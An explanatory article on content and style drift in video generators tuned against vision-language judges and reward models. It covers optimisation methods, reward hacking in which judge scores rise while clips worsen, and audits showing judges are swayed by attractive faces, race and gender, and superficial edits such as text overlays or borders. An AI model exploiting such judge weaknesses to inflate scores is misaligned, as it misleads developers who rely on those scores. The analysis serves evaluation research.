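# Measuring content and distribution drift in generated video after optimisation against a vision-language judge

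## What does it mean for a video generator to drift towards its judge?

A text-to-video generator is a neural network that produces a short clip from a written description, called the prompt. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned video, then adjust it in a second phase, post-training, to bring its output closer to what people want. Human ratings of video are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes in both images and text, as an automatic substitute. This VLM judge scores each generated clip, and the developers change the generator to raise the clips' average score. A VLM judge is one kind of reward model, which is any model whose score is the objective of optimisation. PickScore, an older reward model for images, builds on CLIP, a smaller network that measures how well a picture matches a caption.

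A video generator drifts towards its judge when it starts to produce more of the subjects, colours and camera work that the judge rates highly. This can raise the average score even if each clip is no better than before. Better clips can also raise the average score, and both changes can happen in the same training run, so the average score does not separate them.

### From noise and a prompt to a clip

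A generator is a conditional probability distribution, p(x|c), where for a given prompt c some clips x are likely and others rare. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of post-training methods, describes the latent diffusion transformer as the dominant design in recent systems. In training, an encoder compresses a video, in space and in time, into a much smaller array of numbers called the latent. The training procedure mixes this latent with random noise, and a transformer learns to undo the mixing. In a common variant called rectified flow, the mixture is x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + t·x_1, where x_0 is the clean latent, x_1 is pure noise and t runs from 0 to 1. The transformer receives x_t, t and the prompt, and learns to predict the difference x_1 − x_0.

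To generate a clip, the sampler starts with an array of pure noise. The transformer predicts the direction towards a plausible video for the prompt, and the sampler takes a small step that way. After dozens of these steps, the noise has become a clean latent, which a decoder expands into frames. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so changing it produces a different clip for the same prompt. A clip can be reproduced from its prompt and seed if the sampler adds no further randomness.

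A prompt such as "a woman walks a dog along a street" doesn't specify the time of day, the dog's breed, the country or the camera position, but every clip will still have some time of day and some breed. How often each time or breed appears across many seeds depends largely on the training data, and post-training can shift those frequencies unintentionally.

### How a VLM judge scores a clip

*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes VideoReward, a typical VLM judge that is also called VideoAlign after its project. Its developers collected 16,000 prompts about people, animals, food, vehicles and other everyday subjects, and used 12 generators to make 108,000 clips from them. Annotators compared 182,000 pairs of clips and recorded a winner or a tie on each of three dimensions. Visual quality covers clarity, richness of detail and visual appeal.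 Motion quality covers stability, physical plausibility and whether anything moves visibly. Text alignment covers how well the clip matches the subjects, actions, setting, style and camera movement in the prompt.

The judge is a version of Qwen2-VL, an open VLM, with two billion parameters. It receives the clip at two frames per second, followed by two special markers, the prompt and a third marker. A final layer converts the network's internal state at each marker into a score. The two markers before the prompt give the scores for visual quality and motion quality, and the one after it gives the score for text alignment. Information flows only forwards through the sequence, so the visual and motion scores depend on the frames alone. Liu and colleagues chose this layout because, with a single marker at the end, the same video could receive different visual-quality scores under different prompts.

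Training fits the scores to the annotators' choices. The basic Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that people prefer clip A to clip B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the clips' scores. A one-point gap therefore means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring clip. VideoReward uses an extension of this model that also accounts for ties. On a separate benchmark of about 26,500 annotated pairs, its scores matched the annotators' choices on 73.6% of the pairs with a clear overall winner, where guessing would give 50%. That was better than the earlier video judges in the comparison, but it still got about one in four of these pairs wrong. Judges do favour certain subjects and looks, and errors that consistently lean this way will not average out under optimisation.

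This layout matters for drift because the visual-quality score ignores the prompt, so an attractive look raises that score equally whether or not the user wanted it. Only the text-alignment score can register a mismatch with the prompt, and it makes up a third of the total when Liu and colleagues average the three scores. If the prompt doesn't specify the lighting, even that score has no lighting mismatch to detect.

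### Ways of optimising against a judge

The simplest method, best-of-N selection, does not change the generator. The system generates N clips for the same prompt from different seeds, the judge scores them all, and the user receives the top one. Suppose a fifth of the clips have a golden-hour look, the warm low light of the hour before sunset, and the judge always ranks that look first. The chance that the best of five clips has it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Developers can also fine-tune the generator on clips selected this way.

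Prompt rewriting changes the input instead. A language model expands the user's short prompt into a detailed one, and developers select or train this rewriter according to the judge's scores for the resulting clips. If phrases like "warm evening light" raise the score, the rewriter will end up adding them. The generator's weights don't change, but the same user prompt now produces different videos. Any test for drift has to compare the clip with the user's original prompt, because the clip may match the rewritten prompt perfectly and still differ from what the user asked for.

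Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of clips. VideoDPO, one of the methods that Li and colleagues review, generates several clips per prompt, ranks them by a combined score for visual quality and text match, and pairs winners with losers, giving more weight to pairs with a wide score gap. Training raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, compared with the original generator. Because the probability of a finished clip is intractable to compute for a diffusion model, DPO uses the model's denoising error instead, so the tuned model learns to denoise winners better than the original did and losers less well. Small changes to the loss can have large effects. Liu and colleagues labelled their pairs with VideoReward and tuned one generator with two versions of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty that varied with the noise level, VideoReward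 scored the tuned model above the original for motion on 91% of prompts from a public test set and for visual quality on 88%, but for text alignment on only 28%. With a constant penalty, the tuned model scored higher on most prompts for all three measures, including 68% for text alignment.

In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method, the generator produces a group of clips for each prompt. Each clip's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the denoising steps behind above-average clips more probable and the steps behind the rest less probable. An ordinary deterministic sampler always takes the same steps from a given starting noise, so it has no alternative steps to explore. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) explains that Flow-GRPO solves this by adding fresh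 noise during sampling. Suppose one clip in a group of five has the golden-hour look and scores a point more than the other four, which tie. Its advantage is +2, and theirs is −0.5. A bonus of a hundredth of a point would produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the bonus's size. A faint preference can therefore steer training as strongly as a large one when the clips in a group otherwise score alike.

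The last method, backpropagation through the judge, works because the judge is a neural network, so one can calculate how a small change to the picture would change the score. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) sets out the steps for an image generator. The early denoising steps run as usual, without gradients. Near the end, the procedure switches gradient tracking on, predicts the clean latent from the current noisy one, scores it, and passes the gradient of the score back into the generator's weights. The gradient carries much more information than one number per clip, but Liu and colleagues note that, without special engineering, a VLM judge and a large video decoder together need more memory than existing GPU set-ups have.

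### The distribution that tuning aims for

From here on, the generator before optimisation is the base model, the generator afterwards is the tuned model, and the judge whose score the optimisation raised is the training judge. Most of the training methods add a penalty for moving away from the base model. In its standard form the objective is to maximise

E[r(x, c)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref).

The first term is the tuned model's average score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/p_ref) over clips that the tuned model produces, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. This problem has an exact solution:

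p(x|c) ∝ p_ref(x|c) · exp(r(x, c)/β).

Here x is a clip and c is the prompt. The clip has probability p_ref(x|c) under the base model and p(x|c) under the ideal tuned model, and r(x, c) is the judge's score. β sets how heavily the tuned model is penalised for departing from the base model. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by a constant, which is the same for all clips of a prompt, makes the probabilities sum to one.

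*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula by setting the derivative of the objective to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to one. This gives log p = log p_ref + r/β + constant, and exponentiating gives the formula. The solution is unique. In this notation, a proof in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) shows that any other distribution falls short of the maximum by β times its divergence from the solution. In statistical physics, this form is the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory in the 2000s to language-model tuning, where researchers largely rediscovered it.

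In the golden-hour example, suppose a fifth of the base model's clips for a prompt have the look, the judge gives those clips one extra point but otherwise scores all clips alike, and β is 0.5. The base odds of the look are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Tuning multiplies them by exp(1/0.5) = e², about 7.39, which gives odds of 1.85 and a share of about 65%. The mean score rises by 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45 points. This gain comes entirely from the larger share of golden-hour clips, not from better clips, since the distribution of clips within each group is unchanged.

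How far it moves depends on β. At β = 1 the share would reach 40%, and at β = 0.25 it would reach 93%. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), which deals with image generation, describes what happens as β approaches zero. Small differences in score become enormous differences in probability, and if a single output has the highest score, all the probability collapses onto it.

The same arithmetic also describes a real improvement. If the favoured fifth were instead the clips in which nobody's hands are deformed, their share would still go from 20% to 65% and the mean score would still rise by 0.45, but almost any viewer would agree that the generator had got better. Whatever the reason for the judge's preference, an ideal optimiser raises the score by reweighting what the base model could already produce. To tell whether the generator has really improved, one has to look at which kinds of clips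 became more likely.

### Content, style and distribution drift

Distribution drift is any change in how likely the generator is to produce each possible video for a given prompt. It includes shifts, as when golden-hour clips become more common, and narrowing, as when different seeds start to give nearly the same clip. Every successful tuning run changes these probabilities, so distribution drift is not a fault in itself.

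Two narrower terms describe changes that the prompt did not call for. Content drift is a change in what videos show, such as people, places, objects and actions. Style drift is a change in how they look, such as saturation, contrast, colour grading, lighting, framing and camera movement. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* reports an example of each, though for images and with a reward model built on a diffusion network instead of a VLM. Late in a GRPO run, human figures appeared in scenes whose prompts had not mentioned any, and pictures moved towards anime or illustration when the prompt did not specify a realistic style. The paper shows selected pictures without counts, so its evidence establishes that such drift occurs but not how often.

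Whether a change counts as drift in this sense depends on the prompt. If the prompt is "a harbour at sunset" and the base model often rendered grey daylight, a move to golden light is better adherence, not drift. If the prompt is "a harbour on an overcast morning", the same move is style drift and also an error visible in a single clip. Drift is hardest to detect when the prompt is just "a harbour". A golden clip satisfies that prompt as well as a grey one, so the drift shows only when the proportions over many clips are compared with the base model's.

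Reward hacking, unlike drift, means raising the training judge's score in ways that do not improve, or that worsen, what the score was meant to measure. One can establish drift by counting, without judging quality, but showing reward hacking requires some independent evidence of what the score should have tracked. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, supply such evidence for video. They tuned Cosmos2.5, a video model meant to produce physically reasonable scenes, with two existing GRPO methods. Tuning with DanceGRPO led to garish, heavily stylised clips that ignored parts of the prompt, and tuning with Flow-GRPO led to blurry, jittery ones. Scores rose in both cases, but people who voted without knowing which model had made each clip preferred the base model.

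Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu and colleagues warn that VideoReward can keep giving high scores while people see a marked drop in quality. They attribute this to the judge being differentiable, which makes it easy to manipulate. That cannot be the whole explanation, because GRPO uses only the judge's scores, not its gradient. Ye and colleagues attribute the problem to the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on videos similar to those it was trained on, and the usual penalty compares the tuned model with the base model on clips that the tuned model makes. Once those clips differ enough from the base model's training data, its probabilities no longer restrain the tuned model. When they tested a much larger β, the measured divergence levelled off, but noisy textures still appeared in the videos. The formula above is therefore a guide to what tuning aims for, but actual runs can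 produce a worse model.

Some drift may be welcome. The base model's proportions reflect its training data, and nobody chose them as a target. Li and colleagues remark that pretrained models tend to reproduce average web video, which is often blurred or static. If most users like golden light, a generator that supplies it more often when the prompt leaves the lighting open may serve them better, and the resulting rise in aesthetic score would then reflect a real improvement. But pairwise preferences are weak evidence of the proportions users want, because a user who prefers the golden clip in every comparison can still be annoyed when eight requests for a harbour all return sunsets.

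## Which subjects and looks do judges favour, and how is this tested?

The golden-hour example assumed that the judge gives warm light one extra point. With a real judge, nobody knows the preferences in advance, and a single score does not show which property of a clip raised it. Comparing average scores across ordinary clips does not isolate the effect of warm light either, because clips with warm light may also come from better generators or show simpler scenes, either of which could raise the score.

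In a controlled audit, researchers change one property of an image or video, hold the rest fixed and record whether the judge's score changes. The results show which kinds of drift to look for in a generator tuned against that judge. Much of this work uses still images, and some of it tests CLIP-based reward models instead of VLM judges.

### Changing one property at a time

To audit a judge, researchers alter a copy of an original clip and give the judge both versions with the same prompt. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for a fair test. Viewers must notice the change and prefer the intended version. Only the targeted property should change. The altered clip should resemble something a generator could produce; otherwise, the judge could pick it out by an irrelevant artefact.

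These conditions suit edits that make a clip worse, where a good judge should score the original higher. Other edits should make no difference to the score, such as slightly brightening the picture when the prompt doesn't mention light. If the score consistently rises after such an edit, the judge favours that change. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), an audit of VLM evaluators, covers both kinds of edit. Its benchmark contains errors such as substituted objects, as well as 992 edits that should leave the score unchanged.

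Under the ideal tuning formula with β at 0.1, a judge's preference of only 0.05 points for a look would raise that look's share from 20% to about 29%. Many audits report a correlation between the strength of an edit and the score. This measures how reliably the score follows the edit, not the size of the score gap used in the formula.

### Attractive faces

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, first studied people's choices, because most reward models are trained on them. The 47 participants ranked faces in groups of four, by either image fidelity or aesthetic preference, and afterwards rated how attractive they found each face. They believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each group were real photographs.

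The analysis compared only the two real photographs in each group, which removes generation errors as an explanation. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, both when judging fidelity (p = 0.0018) and aesthetics (p = 0.0006). The effect was larger for aesthetics. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so their rankings may have influenced the ratings.

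Such a bias could distort public leaderboards that convert users' votes between pairs of images into Elo ratings. In simulations with the participants' votes, attractive generated faces led less attractive real ones by about 124 Elo points, or about two wins in every three comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller. Mannering and colleagues chose these match-ups to illustrate a vulnerability, so the 124 points do not estimate the distortion in any existing leaderboard.

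They then audited the reward models by editing 100 portraits with a diffusion autoencoder, a network that can encode a face and decode it with one attribute altered. They changed 40 attributes, including nose shape, hair colour and attractiveness, at four random strengths each, which gave 16,000 images. Of these attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score in four of the five human-preference models (0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS). In the fifth, ImageReward, it came fourth, at 0.30. CLIP did not show this pattern. Many of the preference models started out as CLIP, so the human choices in their later training are a likely source of the bias.

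The autoencoder may have changed more than one thing at a time, such as smoothing the skin while making a face more attractive. Real photographs avoid that problem, and HPSv3's scores still correlated with attractiveness labels at 0.35 on two sets of them. The correlations were also weaker on ordinary generated portraits with full prompts, ranging from 0.07 to 0.35 across five generators and the four most affected reward models. Attractiveness therefore accounted for at most about 12% of the variance in those portraits' scores.

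Mannering and colleagues tested where the bias leads under optimisation using ReNO, a method that adjusts the starting noise to raise a reward model's score and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. They optimised images for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" against the reward model HPSv2.1. With the generator PixArt-α, a separate network's estimate of attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 after 20 steps. The reward also rose, although the pictures now contradicted the prompt. In a smaller test with three prompts, 64 faces changed perceived gender during optimisation, 61 of them from male to female. Anyone tuning against HPSv2.1 therefore has reason to count the ages and genders in the output as well as check that it follows the prompt.

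Developers can partly correct for a judge's known preferences. On faces generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5, adjusting HPSv3's score with a linear function of predicted attractiveness cut the correlation between score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. This correction requires a classifier for the attribute, so it can't address preferences that no one has found.

### Race, gender and sexualised images

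Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used the same noise optimisation to see how image reward models change the people in pictures when the prompt doesn't specify race or gender. They used three generators that turn noise into a picture in a single step. For a prompt such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital", they first searched for starting noise that produced a person of a particular race and gender, such as a Black female doctor. They then adjusted that noise for 100 steps to raise the reward, and classified the person's race and gender before and after. The classifier compared each picture's CLIP encoding with the average encodings of photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender.

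With HPS as the reward, 89.2% of the pictures that initially showed non-White people ended up showing people classified as White. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Optimising for ImageReward also changed more than 39% of the women into men, the opposite of the shift that Mannering and colleagues saw with HPSv2.1.

These percentages need a control because the search had found unusual noise, and almost any disturbance might return the picture to what the generator normally shows for a doctor. Abdel Magid and colleagues also ran the optimisation in reverse, to lower the reward, and non-White subjects then kept their classification more often. This is good evidence that the reward model determines much of the direction of the change.

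A second control, Incompression, replaces the reward model with a formula that measures how much fine detail the picture has. The formula uses no training data, so it has no learned preference for any group. But the main text describes this control as increasing fine detail, while the supplement defines a reward for reducing it. The written results also do not compare the reward models with this control. The reversed runs are therefore the stronger evidence.

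A separate experiment used prompts that did name the person's gender, often with an everyday activity, such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". It measured how often a classifier flagged images as sexual or otherwise unsafe, and what share of the visible person was bare skin. Optimising for PickScore had the largest effect. It raised the rate of flagged images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, and bare skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. These increases are content drift because the prompts did not request them.

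Optimisation shows where a reward model leads, but not which term in the score is responsible. For that, the researchers scored matched sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race and gender, and fitted a regression for each prompt:

score = b₀ + b₁·race + b₂·gender + b₃·(race × gender) + error.

The coefficient b₂ estimates the gap in score between women and men, b₁ does the same for race, and b₃ captures any gap particular to a combination of the two. Many of these coefficients differed significantly from zero, whereas all would be close to zero if the score depended only on image quality. The largest gender gaps mostly came from prompts that named an occupation. Scores tended to be higher for the gender that holds most of the jobs in that occupation, according to US employment statistics. The gaps were smaller in a dataset whose pictures included uniforms and workplaces.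 The images in some sets also differed in earrings, facial hair or background, so a gap may not come from race or gender alone.

An audit with one neutral caption would have missed this dependence on the prompt. The bias of one version of a reward model also doesn't predict the bias of the next. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), a study of social bias in video generators, found a large shift in average gender bias relative to CLIP for HPSv2.0, but no significant shift for HPSv2.1 or PickScore.

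### Brightness, borders and written words

Developers can prompt a general-purpose VLM to act as the judge instead of training a reward model. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eight such models on 500 generated images of people, animals, illustrations, interiors and outdoor scenes. They asked the judges only how well each image matched its prompt. Many images contained deliberate errors, such as four flamingos when the prompt asked for three. The researchers then made superficial changes that left the errors in place.

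Writing the whole prompt across the image raised the average score for every judge and every type of scene. With LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, the average for animals rose from 0.83 to 1.74 points. Drawing boxes around objects raised GPT-4o's average for interiors from 1.14 to 2.05 but lowered some other judges' scores. Brightening the image usually raised the score by a few per cent. GPT-4.1's averages rose by between 0% for outdoor scenes and 6.4% for animals (from 1.17 to 1.25 points). Black borders raised GPT-4.1's averages by between 1.6% and 11.1%. Percentages can exaggerate these effects, because many of the original scores were close to one point.

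A beauty filter on pictures of people raised the score for four judges and lowered it for the other four, with changes between −8.3% and +3.8%. The audit of attractive faces tested models that predict people's overall preferences, whereas Hwang and colleagues asked how well the picture matched the prompt, so the two results do not contradict each other. But the split among judges means we cannot assume that a prompted VLM scores faces as PickScore does.

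Instructing the judge to ignore superficial changes that did not affect the match with the prompt barely helped. In this test, which used only GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the average gain from brightening rose from 5.9% to 6.2%, and the gain from black borders fell only from 10.4% to 10.1%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gain from borders to 7.4% but made the judge more susceptible to boxes.

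Comparing two images directly did not remove the problem either. For four of the five scene types, images that had won at most half of their comparisons won the majority after a superficial change. The researchers showed each pair in both orders because some judges tend to favour whichever image comes first. *AesRM* (2026), which introduces a reward model for video aesthetics, also checks for this effect.

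A generator under optimisation can easily learn to make brighter pictures, and one that renders legible text could start writing parts of the prompt into its scenes. Hwang and colleagues edited finished images rather than training a generator, so their results show an incentive for such drift but do not show that it occurs.

### Frame order in video

Only the IsoVRBench audit deals directly with video. It contains 8,000 pairs of clips, 1,000 for each of eight interventions. Each pair has an original clip from a large version of the open generator Wan2.2 and an altered clip, which should always be the worse of the two.

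Temporal Shuffle cuts the original into six segments and reorders them so that none stays in place. Frame Hold keeps 8 to 12 frames and repeats each until the next kept frame, which makes the motion stutter. Both reuse the original frames, so the judge can learn little from how single frames look. Another intervention regenerates the movement between fixed frames. Attribute Edit changes one detail in the prompt, renders a new clip from the same seed and scores it against the original prompt. Reduced Steps renders the clip with 8 denoising steps instead of 50. The remaining three interventions use a weaker generator, so several properties change together, as in ordinary preference data.

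Human raters checked 45 pairs for each intervention and agreed with the intended answer on 347 of the 360 pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for some of the judges on five of the interventions. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Temporal Shuffle | Frame Hold | Attribute Edit | Reduced Steps | Weaker generator (5B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 60.8 | 71.6 | 74.1 | 78.5 | 77.9 |
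| PickScore | 45.0 | 54.2 | 78.0 | 68.0 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.9 | 64.7 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.1 | 60.8 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 82.6 |
| Human raters | 100 | 93 | 98 | 84 | 98 |

VideoReward scored highest on shuffled clips, at 60.8%. PickScore scores each frame separately, so it cannot detect a change in their order. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL receive several frames together but did only slightly better than chance, though neither was trained as a video reward model. A few models scored far below 50%, partly because ties counted as errors. LiFT, for example, scored 11.9% on shuffled clips, but 43.0% with ties excluded.

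Judges usually sample only a few frames, so they might have seen too little of the clip. Li and colleagues tested this by varying the number of frames from 4 to 48. VideoReward improved to 66.1% on shuffled clips at its best setting, while GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL got worse. More frames helped far more with stuttering, which a judge can detect from identical neighbouring frames, than with shuffling, which requires relating frames that are further apart. The failure is not inherent in the architecture, because two models with VideoReward's design reached 84.9% and 89.5% on new prompts after training on pairs from the same interventions.

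Video-language models show a related weakness when they describe clips instead of scoring them. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that described a candle as melting, although the clip was reversed and the candle visibly rebuilt itself. The model apparently relied more on what normally happens to candles than on the order of the frames.

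### Why a property the judge misses can get worse

If two clips differ only in a property the judge is insensitive to, they get the same score, and under the ideal tuning formula their relative odds don't change. But the property deteriorates when it competes with something the judge rewards. For example, suppose half of the base model's clips have lively motion and half are nearly still, and the still ones score half a point more because their frames are sharper. If the judge doesn't penalise the missing motion and β is 0.5, the share of still clips rises from 50% to 73%. A half-point penalty for stillness would prevent this shift.

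The developers of the video generator LongCat-Video reported that optimising against a reward led to static clips, and they countered this by combining several rewards, according to *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026). That paper applies the single-property method to reward models for video editing by suppressing the motion in a clip and testing whether the score changes.

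Tuning could produce clips with events in the wrong order, such as a glass filling before anyone pours, though it is unlikely to produce clips in six shuffled segments. A judge that often misses a complete reshuffle can't be relied on to catch misordered events, so an evaluator needs another way to check for them.

### Recognising the generator instead of the quality

A judge's accuracy on standard benchmarks does not show whether it is sensitive to frame order. Across nine reward models, Li and colleagues found no significant rank correlation between accuracy on shuffled clips and results on any of five published benchmarks. Three of these benchmarks compare clips from generators of very different quality, so a judge can score well by recognising the better generator, without using frame order.

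A judge could do well on some benchmarks of video pairs by recognising the typical look of each generator. One test of this shortcut used a predictor with no access to the videos. For each pair, it picked the generator that beat the other more often in the rest of the data. It matched the human choice on 77.4% of pairs in VideoGen-RewardBench, 74.1% in GenAI-Bench and 78.2% in VBench-2.0. VideoReward, which does use the videos, matched it on 73.2%, 69.9% and 50.6% of the same pairs.

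There is some evidence that VideoReward favours generators that appeared in its training data. On VBench-2.0, it rated the two such generators above their human win rates and the other two below theirs. With four generators, that pattern would arise by chance one time in eight, so the evidence is weak. If the effect is real, tuning against VideoReward could shift a generator's style towards that of the models in VideoReward's training data, whether or not the clips improved.

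### Colour, lighting and camera work

Literature searches found no audit that changes only the colour grading, lighting or shot type of a video and measures the effect on a video judge's score. None of IsoVRBench's interventions does this either. This is a serious gap, since these are some of the changes people most often associate with optimised video.

The nearest test for video is in *From Legacy to Contemporary* (2026), a paper on giving old footage a modern colour palette. A VLM rated how modern the colours looked in the output of eight methods on 15 videos. It gave many visibly different results almost the same score, so the researchers used human raters instead. However, the outputs were not single-property edits, and a judge that cannot rate how modern colours look might still respond to colour when rating overall quality.

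Evidence from images suggests that a vision-language judge would favour some looks over others. In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026), VLMs compared pairs of pictures and gave brief reasons. They mostly cited saturated, vivid hues when judging colourfulness, and sharpness, fine detail and balanced exposure when judging overall quality. The stated reasons may not be what determined the verdicts, so a controlled edit would be more informative.

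Reward models also differ in the colours they score highly. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of inpainting (filling in a missing part of a picture), reported from sample outputs that HPSv2 favours bright, vivid and detailed images, while PickScore leans towards dim light, muted colours and simple compositions. An evaluator who checks only for oversaturation could therefore miss the drift that PickScore encourages. The results of tuning also depended on the base model. With HPSv2 as the reward, one inpainting model produced glaring light and unnatural colours, while another produced attractive pictures.

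Colour grading would be the easiest of the missing audits to run. Standard editing software can apply the same colour curve to every frame at several strengths without changing content or motion. The judge can then score each version under prompts that request the look, exclude it or don't mention it. Lighting is harder to test because moving a light source also changes shadows and reflections. Shot type is harder still because a wider view shows parts of the scene that were outside the original clip.

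## How are changes in subject, colour and camera style counted?

An audit identifies which features a judge scores more highly, but a generator tuned against that judge may not produce them more often. To check, evaluators generate clips with the base and tuned models, label what each clip shows and how it looks, and compare the totals.

### Comparing clips in pairs

Both models receive the same prompts and seeds, so each pair of clips starts from the same noise and, after light tuning, often has a similar layout. Comparing the clips in pairs removes much of the variation between prompts that could hide a small shift. The prompts should leave the property under test open. "A kitchen in the morning" works well for counting people because it allows a person without asking for one.

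An object detector can label the clips, or several VLMs can answer a narrow question about each one, such as whether a person is visible. The training judge is a poor choice because tuning may have steered the generator towards clips that this judge mislabels.

Suppose evaluators make one base clip and one tuned clip for each of 200 prompts, none of which mentions a person. A person appears in 60 base clips and 92 tuned clips, distributed as follows.

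| | Person in tuned clip | No person in tuned clip |
|---|---|---|
| Person in base clip | 52 | 8 |
| No person in base clip | 40 | 100 |

McNemar's test uses only the 48 prompts on which the two clips differ. If tuning had no effect on how often people appear, a gain would be as likely as a loss, and we would expect about 24 of each. The statistic is the squared difference between gains and losses, divided by their sum:

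(40 − 8)² / (40 + 8) = 32² / 48 ≈ 21.

If there were no real effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in about one test in twenty and would exceed 21 in only a few tests in a million. The share of clips with a person rose from 30% to 46%, an increase of 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 10 to 22). Ignoring the pairing would widen the interval to about 7 to 25 points.

The test detects only a net change. If tuning added people to 40 kitchen videos and removed them from 40 landscape videos, the statistic would be zero, so it helps to look at gains and losses by prompt type as well.

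Evaluators often generate several clips per prompt. This improves the estimate for each prompt, but ten clips of the same kitchen are likely to resemble one another, so they do not count as ten independent observations. Evaluators therefore usually calculate, for each prompt, the share of each model's clips that show a person, and then test the differences between the two models' shares across prompts.

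### Errors in the labels

Labelling errors usually make a real shift look smaller. Suppose a detector reports a person in 90% of the clips that contain one and 5% of the clips that don't. If the true share of clips with a person rose from 30% to 46%, the measured share would rise from 30.5% to 44.1%, which is 13.6 points instead of 16.

Detection errors that differ between the two models are more serious, because they can create an apparent shift where none exists. If tuning makes clips sharper, the detector might find people in 95% of the tuned clips that contain them, but in only 80% of the base clips that do. If 30% of each model's clips contain people, the measured share would rise from 24% to 28.5%, even with no false detections. Human checkers should label a random sample from each model without knowing which model made which clip, and the evaluators should report the error rates for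 the two models separately.

### Testing many attributes

A checklist might cover 50 attributes, from dogs and umbrellas to night scenes. Testing each one at the usual 5% significance threshold would produce two or three false alarms on average, even if tuning had changed nothing. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 50 attributes would need a p-value below 0.001. The rise in people described above would easily meet this threshold. The correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it can miss modest shifts.

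The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. Evaluators sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, find the highest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05·k/m, and accept the first k results. If the tests are independent, false alarms make up at most 5% of the accepted results on average. This suits a first search for drift, where a false alarm leads only to a follow-up test on new prompts.

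### Who appears in tuned video

*From Preferences to Prejudice* introduces VideoBiasEval, a framework that applies this kind of count to the people in generated video. It uses 42 verbs, such as bake, drive, pray and sweep, that earlier research linked to gender or ethnic stereotypes. Each verb has one neutral prompt, such as "A person is baking" followed by a fixed description of the setting. Another 294 prompts combine the same verbs with seven ethnic groups, as in "An East Asian person is baking". No prompt specifies the person's gender. The framework generates ten clips per prompt from different seeds.

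Three open VLMs (Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5) label the main character's apparent gender and ethnicity in 16 frames of each clip. The framework takes a majority vote over the frames for each VLM, then combines the three results. The researchers used several models because single VLMs often gave unstable labels or labelled attributes that were not visible. However, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL come from the same family, so they may share some errors.

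Three people checked 400 clips. Their judgments correlated with the ensemble's at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity, and their majority label matched the ensemble's on 99.0% of clips for gender and 83.3% for ethnicity. The gender counts are therefore more reliable than the ethnicity counts. The labels describe how the generated person looks, and the only gender options are "man" and "woman".

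The gender score for a verb and ethnic group is

(N_man − N_woman) / (N_man + N_woman),

which is +1 if all the clips show men, −1 if all show women and 0 if the numbers are equal. A second metric, temporal attribute stability, is the share of frames whose label matches the label for the whole clip. If a clip counts as showing a woman but 4 of its 16 frames receive the label "man", its stability is 75%.

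The main experiment started from a fast version of VideoCrafter-2, an open video generator. The researchers had made this version by distillation, which trains a model to reproduce a slower model's output in fewer steps. They tuned it separately against HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore by passing each reward model's gradient back through the decoded frames. All three reward models score single images and are built on CLIP, so the experiment gives direct evidence about video generators but not about VLM judges.

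| Model | Gender score | Share of men | Ethnicity label constant in all frames | Gender label constant in all frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.80 | 90% | 56.7% | 88.5% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.0 | 0.91 | 96% | 70.5% | 98.3% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.1 | 0.23 | 61% | 83.3% | 94.4% |
| Tuned with PickScore | 0.37 | 69% | 75.6% | 94.1% |

A gender score of g corresponds to a share of men equal to (1 + g)/2. All three changes in the average score had p-values below 0.001 in paired tests across the 42 verbs. They count as content drift because the prompts did not specify gender, even though two of the changes brought the output closer to an equal split.

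The averages also don't show differences between groups. With PickScore, the share of men fell from 86% to 57% in clips of East Asian people, but only from 93% to 86% in clips of Latino people.

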